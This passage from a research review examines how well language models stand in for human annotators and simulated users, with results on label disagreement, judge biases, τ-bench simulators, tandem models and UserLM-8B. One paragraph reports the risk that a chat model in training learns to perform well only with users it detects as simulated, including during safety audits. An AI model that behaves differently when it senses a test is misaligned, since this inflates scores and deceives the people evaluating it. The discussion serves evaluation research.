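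A reward model that predicted a range of scores for each reply was better at identifying pairs that divided raters. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, compared with 0.44 and 0.49 for the standard model trained on every label. The two models were about equally accurate at predicting which reply people preferred. Realistic labels are therefore more useful when the reward model can represent disagreement.

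### Random noise and consistent minorities

Randomly flipping labels can make a stand-in's preferences less extreme without making its disagreements realistic. If a stand-in chooses A with probability p and the researcher flips 25% of its labels, the new share for A is 0.25 + 0.5p. A 95% preference becomes 72.5%, and a unanimous one becomes 75%. The flips reduce the reward gap, but the flip rate is the same for questions of taste and obvious errors.

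Suppose one reply is longer than the other in half of all pairs. On these pairs, 40% of people always choose the shorter reply and the rest always choose the longer one. Everyone agrees on the remaining pairs, so 20% of all labels are minority labels. A stand-in that starts with the majority label for every pair and then has 20% of its labels flipped produces the same overall rate.

| | People | Majority labels with 20% flipped |
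|---|---|---|
| Pairs that differ in length | 60 / 40 | 80 / 20 |
| Other pairs | 100 / 0 | 80 / 20 |
| Minority labels overall | 20% | 20% |

A reward model trained on the flipped labels would underestimate how many people like short replies and predict weaker preferences on the other pairs than people actually have. The noise also hides that the same people prefer short replies each time, which a developer would need to know to offer them a different assistant.

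Real annotators have consistent habits. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, studied four people who judged whether one sentence followed from another and explained their answers. A classifier identified the annotator 57% of the time from a single label and explanation, compared with 25% by chance, and 96% of the time from the average of 50 examples by the same person. Accuracy would probably be lower with labels alone, because the explanations also reveal writing style.

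A base model can learn some of these habits from an annotator's earlier labels. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained the base version of Llama 3 8B on nearly 148,000 labels from 2,614 people, covering intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment. Adding an identification number for each annotator improved the predictions much more than adding age, gender, race and education. The demographics helped mainly when someone had a unique combination of traits, which the model could use as an identification number.

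The version with identification numbers also did better on texts that people disagreed about. But for annotators who were not in the training data, neither the numbers nor the demographic details helped. The method can therefore extend existing annotators' labelling to new items, but it cannot create realistic new annotators. Orlikowski and colleagues did not train a chat version for comparison, so the result doesn't show that a base model is the better starting point.

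Persona prompts need no training data, but they may not reproduce the way human annotators disagree. In *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum*, Sarumi, Welch and colleagues (2025) had Llama 2 13B adopt personas based on the original annotators and label hate speech and abuse. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's α, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On tweets about Brexit, α was 0.35 for the human annotators and between 0.55 and 0.81 for the personas, depending on the prompt and temperature.

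On conversations with chatbots, agreement was 0.65 among people and between 0.60 and 0.93 among the personas, falling to about the human level at the highest temperature. However, when Sarumi and colleagues compared individual labels on this dataset, six of the eight individual personas did not resemble any human annotator. A researcher who checked only overall agreement could easily miss this.

### Following written guidelines

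Annotation projects usually give people instructions, and base models are worse than chat models at following instructions without examples. Sorensen and colleagues gave models a description of each task and a question, then added up the probability the models assigned to all the valid answers. The total was only about half for base models and nearly 100% for chat models. On a separate set of 22 writing tasks whose rules a program could check, fewer than 20% of the base models' outputs were valid, compared with more than 70% for chat models.

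Worked examples help base models produce valid outputs, and Bai and colleagues included them for this kind of labelling. But a few examples can also skew a model's estimate of how often people disagree. Ni and colleagues found that adding five examples worsened chat models' predictions of how raters would split in every comparison on HelpSteer2, although it improved most predictions on randomly chosen hate speech items. They did not test whether base models have the same problem.

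Giving a valid label is also easier than applying a guideline correctly. A model might answer every item with either "safe" or "unsafe" but ignore the rule that separates them. A better test would be to change one rule, such as whether educational quotations of offensive language are allowed, and check whether the right labels change. None of the matched comparisons here included such a test.

Human annotators misapply guidelines too. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes disagreements caused by mistakes, unclear wording and different values. For example, an annotator may mistakenly label a whole conversation as unsafe when the instructions cover only the chatbot's reply. Better training could correct that mistake, but unclear wording has to be fixed in the policy itself. If annotators hold different values, the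 developer has to decide how to take them into account.

A stand-in that copies the full human distribution would reproduce all three kinds of disagreement. That is useful for predicting how an annotation project will turn out, but a developer labelling training data may want to keep the differences in values and remove the mistakes. Matching the overall split doesn't help the developer separate the two, because the split doesn't show why raters chose their labels.

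Training may combine a base model's variety with better instruction following. Sorensen and colleagues trained base models on data from more than 40 sources, including many examples of people answering differently. Each training example described a task, then listed several inputs and answers, and the model learned to predict only the answers. On new tasks, the trained models assigned more than 90% of the total probability to valid answers.

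The trained models' answers also stayed close to the target distributions, most of which came from people. They matched these distributions better than the original base models did in 10 of 21 comparisons, equally well in 10 and worse in 1. In all three families, the trained models assigned the Chatbot Arena votes a higher likelihood than both the base and chat versions did. Their accuracy stayed close to that of the base models, so the gain came mainly from more realistic probabilities.

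### Biases in model judges

Model judges can also have preferences that people don't share. For example, a judge may favour its own writing over better human work. If a judge with this bias labels training data, the next model may learn to write like the judge. The risk is greatest when only one of the two replies being compared comes from the judge or a closely related model.

Other biases affect choices between two model-written replies. Zhang and colleagues examined cases in which people disagreed about whether a chatbot should comply with a request or refuse it. Given a widely used judging prompt, a model judge preferred the reply that complied in 68% of cases, preferred the refusal in 18%, and called the rest ties. The judge was also no less decisive when people were divided. On MultiPref, it picked a winner in 76% of the most divided pairs and 73% of the pairs on which people agreed.

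Removing a bias from a stand-in can make it match people less closely. In experiments by Dubois and colleagues, both human and simulated labellers preferred longer replies. A stand-in meant to predict human choices should reproduce this preference, but a developer who considers it a mistake would want to correct it.

Base models might avoid some habits that judges acquire in post-training, but they could still favour familiar text. Dsouza and Kovatchev's perplexity method would make this worse, because it always picks the reply that is more predictable to the model. Asking the model to answer with a letter, as Bai and colleagues did, separates the judgement from the probability of the reply. A fair comparison would use pairs in which people prefer the human-written reply, and measure how often the base and chat versions of the same model each choose the model-written one.

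## Simulating users in conversation

Developers have another model play the user when they test or train an assistant on conversations. A fixed list of prompts is enough to test answers to single questions, but in a conversation the user's next message depends on the assistant's last reply. An old chat log stops being useful once a new assistant replies differently, so every new version needs new conversations, and training needs many more than testing does.

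### What an unrealistic user distorts

An assistant looks better than it is when simulated users are easier to deal with than real ones. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 simulators play the customer in 165 tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent changes bookings or orders for a customer. The same agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulators. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's, and only 1% had three words or fewer, compared with 29% of people's. Simulators also tended to give the agent more details at once and made fewer accusations.

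A simulator can estimate an agent's average success rate fairly accurately and still misidentify which tasks are hard. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) used 18 τ-bench tasks on which an agent's success rate with simulated customers ranged evenly from 0% to 100%. With people in the United States, the agent succeeded 45% of the time, close to the simulated average of 50%. But it succeeded 31% of the time on tasks it had always failed with the simulator, and only 39% of the time on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%.

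Part of this gap is chance, because the researchers sorted the tasks using only five simulated runs each. Assuming every success rate was equally likely beforehand, another simulated run would succeed about 14% of the time on the first group and 57% on the second. The results with people are well outside that range.

Replacing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.5 as the simulated customer raised the same agent's success rate from 67% to 76%, which a developer could mistake for an improvement in the agent. Seshadri and colleagues also examined 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. The agent alone was at fault in 49% of the failures with simulated customers and 24% of those with people, so a developer who relied on the simulation would spend too little time on misunderstandings between the agent and its users. The simulator also predicted results less accurately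 for speakers of African American Vernacular English, with an average error of 20 percentage points, compared with 12 for speakers of Standard American English.

An unrealistic simulated user can also distort the reward in training. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 the survey that people filled in after each conversation. GPT-5.1 overrated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the scale, and the agent's overall performance by 18%. An agent trained on such ratings would be rewarded for conversations that people found robotic. τ-bench's automatic check is not a ready substitute, since people judged 71% of the conversations it marked as failures to be successful.

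A model may also behave differently if it can tell that the user is simulated. Kang and colleagues warn that a chat model in training could learn to do better only with simulated users, which would raise its scores without helping real ones. Safety tests face a similar risk, which is one reason the low realism scores of Petri's audits matter. Kang and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, training the simulator against a classifier that reads the chat model's internal activity, until the classifier can no longer tell real users from simulated ones.

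Neither τ-bench study tested an ordinary base model. The simulators were prompted chat models, plus four models in the larger study that developers had fine-tuned to imitate users or behave like humans. The human participants were playing assigned roles, so they may have been more patient or less careful than customers with their own money at stake.

### Predicting a real user's next message

Kang and colleagues did compare base and chat models, on a simpler task. They cut off real conversations just before one person's message and had each model write that message eight times. The conversations came from five collections:

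- Reddit threads
- WildChat and LMSYS-Chat, two sets of logs from people using chatbots
- MultiWOZ, in which one person helps another find and book places such as restaurants
- DialOp, in which two people plan a trip

The base models received the conversation as plain text ending with the next speaker's label, and the researchers cut off anything a model wrote after that speaker's message. The chat models received the same conversation with an instruction to continue as the user. The full results cover six of the study's seven matched pairs.

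One measure was perplexity, which is e raised to the average negative log-likelihood per token. A perplexity of 10 means the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens. In all six pairs and all five collections, the base model had a lower perplexity on people's messages than the chat model. On Reddit, the Qwen3 14B base model had a perplexity of 13 on people's messages and 21 on its own. The chat version had 86 on people's messages and 3 on its own, so it assigned high probability to a style that people seldom use.

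On every collection except DialOp, all the base models had higher perplexity on their own messages than on people's, sometimes more than twice as high. Some of their variety may therefore be noise. Alternatively, the models may have seen some of these public conversations in pretraining, which would make the real messages easier to predict.

The other main measure was MAUVE, which compares how human and model messages spread over clusters of meaning. If P and Q are the human and model distributions over the clusters, MAUVE compares each of them with a mixture of the two:

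R = λP + (1 − λ)Q.

KL(P ‖ R) reflects what the model leaves out, and KL(Q ‖ R) reflects what it writes that people rarely do. Using a mixture avoids the infinite penalty that KL(P ‖ Q) would give for a missing cluster. As λ goes from 0 to 1, the points

(exp(−c × KL(Q ‖ R)), exp(−c × KL(P ‖ R)))

trace a curve, where c is a fixed constant. MAUVE is the area under this curve, which is 1 when the two distributions are identical. The table gives the scores for the three larger pairs, with the base model first.

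| | Reddit | WildChat | LMSYS-Chat | MultiWOZ | DialOp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.97 / 0.90 | 0.97 / 0.62 | 0.95 / 0.70 | 0.67 / 0.67 | 0.59 / 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.97 / 0.77 | 0.97 / 0.50 | 0.95 / 0.60 | 0.71 / 0.75 | 0.56 / 0.40 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.96 / 0.78 | 0.97 / 0.87 | 0.95 / 0.83 | 0.71 / 0.51 | 0.64 / 0.08 |

On Reddit and the chatbot logs, these base models scored between 0.95 and 0.97, while the chat models scored between 0.50 and 0.90. The base models did much worse on MultiWOZ and DialOp, where the user is given goals, and Qwen2.5's chat model slightly beat its base model on MultiWOZ. Tests of AI agents resemble MultiWOZ and DialOp more than Reddit, so base models may do worse on those tests than the scores near 1 suggest.

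MAUVE's score also doesn't depend on which conversation a message belongs to. Shuffling a model's messages among the conversations would leave the score the same, even though most of the messages would then make no sense. In one WildChat conversation, a person asked whether the chatbot was ChatGPT 4 and then wrote, "What version are you". Mistral's base model continued with "How can we make you the me?" and its chat model with "What can you do?" The base model's message has the roughness of real typing but hardly makes sense.

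Human judges would notice that, but they can miss a lack of variety. In *SWE-Together* (2026), annotators compared pairs of coding conversations, one with a real user and one with a simulated user. They mistook the simulated user for the real one in 46% of 312 judgements, which is not reliably different from guessing. A simulator that always played the same typical user could also pass such a test. Kang and colleagues add that a rate well above 50% is not a sign of realism either. Judges in an earlier Turing test took a GPT model for the human 70% of the time, which means they could tell the two apart but labelled them wrongly.

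### How users reveal what they want

In DialOp, each user has a private list of preferences for the trip. Kang and colleagues used a language model to count the preferences expressed in each message. On average, people expressed 0.9 per message, base models 0.9 to 1.2, and chat models 2.8 to 6.6.

In one conversation, the assistant opened by asking how the user was. The human user replied, "Great, I'm alright! Thanks," and the base model's reply was almost the same. The chat model's reply went straight to a request for recommendations, preferably where "it's COVID friendly and places have outdoor seating".

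The counts somewhat overstate the difference because chat models tended to copy the list's wording, which the counting model can easily detect, while base models paraphrased it. Still, an assistant that receives the whole list in the first message doesn't have to ask good questions.

Kang and colleagues also labelled MultiWOZ messages by function, such as greeting, requesting or informing. They then compared how often each sequence of functions occurred with real and simulated users. The table shows the Jensen–Shannon distance between the two distributions, where 0 means they are identical. The last row is for a combination of two models described below.

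| | One turn | Two turns | Three turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B base | 0.181 | 0.277 | 0.330 |
| Mistral Small 24B chat | 0.195 | 0.299 | 0.346 |
| Qwen2.5 14B base | 0.175 | 0.272 | 0.325 |
| Qwen2.5 14B chat | 0.119 | 0.273 | 0.321 |
| Qwen3 14B base | 0.180 | 0.282 | 0.331 |
| Qwen3 14B chat | 0.184 | 0.354 | 0.389 |
| Tandem model | 0.088 | 0.219 | 0.280 |

The Qwen2.5 14B chat model matched or beat its base model, and the smaller Qwen2.5 chat model beat its base model at all three lengths, so base models do not always follow the structure of a task-oriented conversation better than chat models. Only one message in each sequence is simulated and the rest come from the real conversation, so the test doesn't show how far a simulated user would drift over a whole conversation. Some of the distance also comes from the labelling program, which agreed with the human annotators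 on 88.6% of real messages.

### Tandem models

In a tandem model, the base model writes several possible next messages, and a chat model reads them along with the conversation and picks one. The chat model must copy the message word for word, so it can reject a nonsensical message but cannot rewrite a good one in its own style. In one version, the chat model writes down the user's beliefs, desires and intentions, then scores every candidate. In another, it goes through the candidates in order and takes the first one that meets all the criteria.

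With Mistral's base model as the writer and Qwen3's chat model as the selector, the distance on three-turn sequences was 0.280. Mistral's base model scored 0.330 alone. The worst of the larger models, at 0.389, was the same Qwen3 chat model writing its own messages, so a poor simulator can still be a useful selector. (A smaller chat model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 0.407.)

On MultiWOZ, the tandem model also raised Mistral's MAUVE score from 0.67 to 0.87. When Qwen3's chat model both wrote the candidates and chose among them, the score was only 0.10, so the gain depends on having a base model write them. It also depends on which base model writes them, since the score fell from 0.71 to 0.40 with Qwen3's base model.

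Selection can also reduce variety. Kang and colleagues measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many of the eight messages differ in meaning. On WildChat, the score was 6.0 for Mistral's base model, 5.5 for its chat model and 5.1 for the tandem model. The tandem model's diversity was below the chat model's here, although they describe it as close to the base model's.

This follows from choosing the best candidate. Suppose 20% of users would thank the assistant, and the selector always prefers a message that does. With eight candidates, at least one will contain thanks 83% of the time, so 83% of the simulated users will thank the assistant. Taking the first acceptable message is safer because it keeps the base model's proportions among acceptable messages.

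In *User Simulation via Language Models*, Kang (2026) says that a minimal version of this method produced the interview-based life stories for simulated survey respondents.

### Models trained on real users' messages

Better instructions may not be enough to make a chat model simulate users realistically. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on the same tasks. But the share with long dashes rose from 59% to 73%, compared with 2% for people, and the overall realism score fell from 71 to 65 out of 100.

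In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) instead trained models to write the user's side of a conversation. They started from base versions of Llama and used about 344,000 WildChat conversations. For each conversation, GPT-4o wrote a general summary of what the user wanted, and the model learned to produce each user message from that summary and the conversation so far. It also learned to output a special marker where the real user had stopped.

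The table compares the larger of the two resulting models, UserLM-8B, with prompted chat models. All figures are out of 100.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 8B chat | UserLM-8B | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words in first messages | 74 | 81 | 95 | 94 |
| Word overlap with the summary (lower is better) | 8 | 24 | 3 | 2 |
| Ending the conversation at the right point | 1 | 4 | 64 | – |
| Rated human by an AI-text detector | 3 | 0 | 80 | 90 |
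| Staying in the user's role | 39 | 63 | 94 | – |
| Sticking to the original request | 71 | 78 | 95 | – |

Naous and colleagues tested whether a model stayed in its role as the user by having the simulated user ask a multiple-choice question and the assistant reply that it didn't know. When GPT-4o played the user, it often went back to acting as an assistant and answered the question itself.

They then used the simulators to test GPT-4o as an assistant on 65 mathematics and programming tasks. It scored 74.6% when GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8B did. They consider the lower figure more realistic, but they did not run these tasks with real users. UserLM-8B conveyed only about 76% of the required information and was much more likely to add demands not in the task, such as a particular name for a function. Real users do these things too, but an assistant can also fail because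 the simulator left out something a person would have mentioned.

Being a better assistant doesn't reliably make a model a better or worse simulator, so the claim that better assistants make worse simulators is too strong. In both the Llama and GPT-4o families, the larger chat model did better on three of the six measures, though some of the differences were tiny. Zhou and colleagues found that more capable GPT models generally simulated users more realistically, but capability didn't reliably predict realism in other families.

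The results more clearly support starting from a base model. At both sizes, base models trained on user messages had lower perplexity on new conversations than their chat versions trained the same way. But without this training, the base models did worse than the chat models. On WildChat, with the summary in the prompt, the Llama 3 8B base model had a perplexity of 48, the chat model 21 and UserLM-8B 4.

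Kang and colleagues found the opposite order on WildChat with the newer Llama 3.1 8B, at 4.3 for the base model and 5.3 for the chat model. They left out opening messages, which are hard to predict because no conversation comes before them. Naous and colleagues included these messages and chose the chat models' prompt for its low perplexity. The format may also matter, as it did for base models in the behavioural experiments. Neither study varied these factors separately.

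Later tests of UserLM-8B had mixed results. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared seven simulators with real users in 1,000 conversations. UserLM-8B was much closer than prompted chat models to real users in the kinds of feedback it gave the assistant, with a total variation distance of 0.07, compared with 0.25 to 0.45. It wrote 90 words per conversation, compared with 150 for real users and 309 to 2,102 for the chat models. But some of the test conversations came from WildChat, on which UserLM-8B was trained. Its recommended settings also reject any message longer than 25 words, so its brevity is partly imposed. Liu and colleagues did not test an ordinary base model.

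On τ-bench, UserLM-8B did worse than most chat models. Zhou and colleagues gave it a realism score of 62, against 76 for the best simulator and 93 for people. It packed nearly twice as many order numbers and similar details into each message as people did, and it sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. Agents succeeded less often with it than with people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to its weak instruction following rather than to greater realism. A lower success rate therefore doesn't by itself show that a simulator is realistic.

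Training on conversations from the intended setting may work better. In *DIAL* (2025), simulators fine-tuned on real conversations revealed a chatbot's faults about as often as real users did. Prompted simulators were too compliant and revealed fewer.

### Where base models fail

Base models sometimes write messages that do not belong in the conversation, and they can lose track of what the user wanted. Kang and colleagues do not measure how often this happens, but even a low rate would affect many conversations. If 3% of a simulated user's messages are off-topic, about 26% of conversations with ten user messages will contain at least one.

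Forgotten goals are a particular problem for agent tests, in which a task may depend on one detail. In one MultiWOZ conversation, the user's task was to find a college to visit and get its phone number, postcode and area. The human user asked for all three. Mistral's base model asked for a college but did not ask for these details, so an agent could satisfy this simulated user without completing the task. The chat model also did poorly, asking whether the restaurant could take large groups just after it had confirmed a table for eight.

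Base models can also produce abusive or otherwise harmful text, because they have not had the training that discourages it. Some of this text is realistic, and a test of content moderation may need it. When real people will read the messages, Kang and colleagues suggest having the selector in a tandem model filter them.

Actions are harder to simulate than speech because the training text contains people's accounts of what they did, not records of the actions. People also often fail to do what they say they will. Kang and colleagues therefore recommend moving the simulated time forward and asking what the person has just done, instead of what they will do.

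Both base and chat models also tend to have more knowledge than the person they simulate. A model playing a struggling student may fail to make realistic mistakes, which makes it a poor test for a tutoring system. Base models can reproduce many typical misconceptions, but usually less often than people have them. Kang and colleagues are exploring a tandem model in which the selector estimates how likely someone with the user's background would be to know a fact. If the estimate is 30%, the selector would accept 30% of the answers that use the fact and have the base model answer again without it in the other cases. This would work only if the selector can estimate what different people know.
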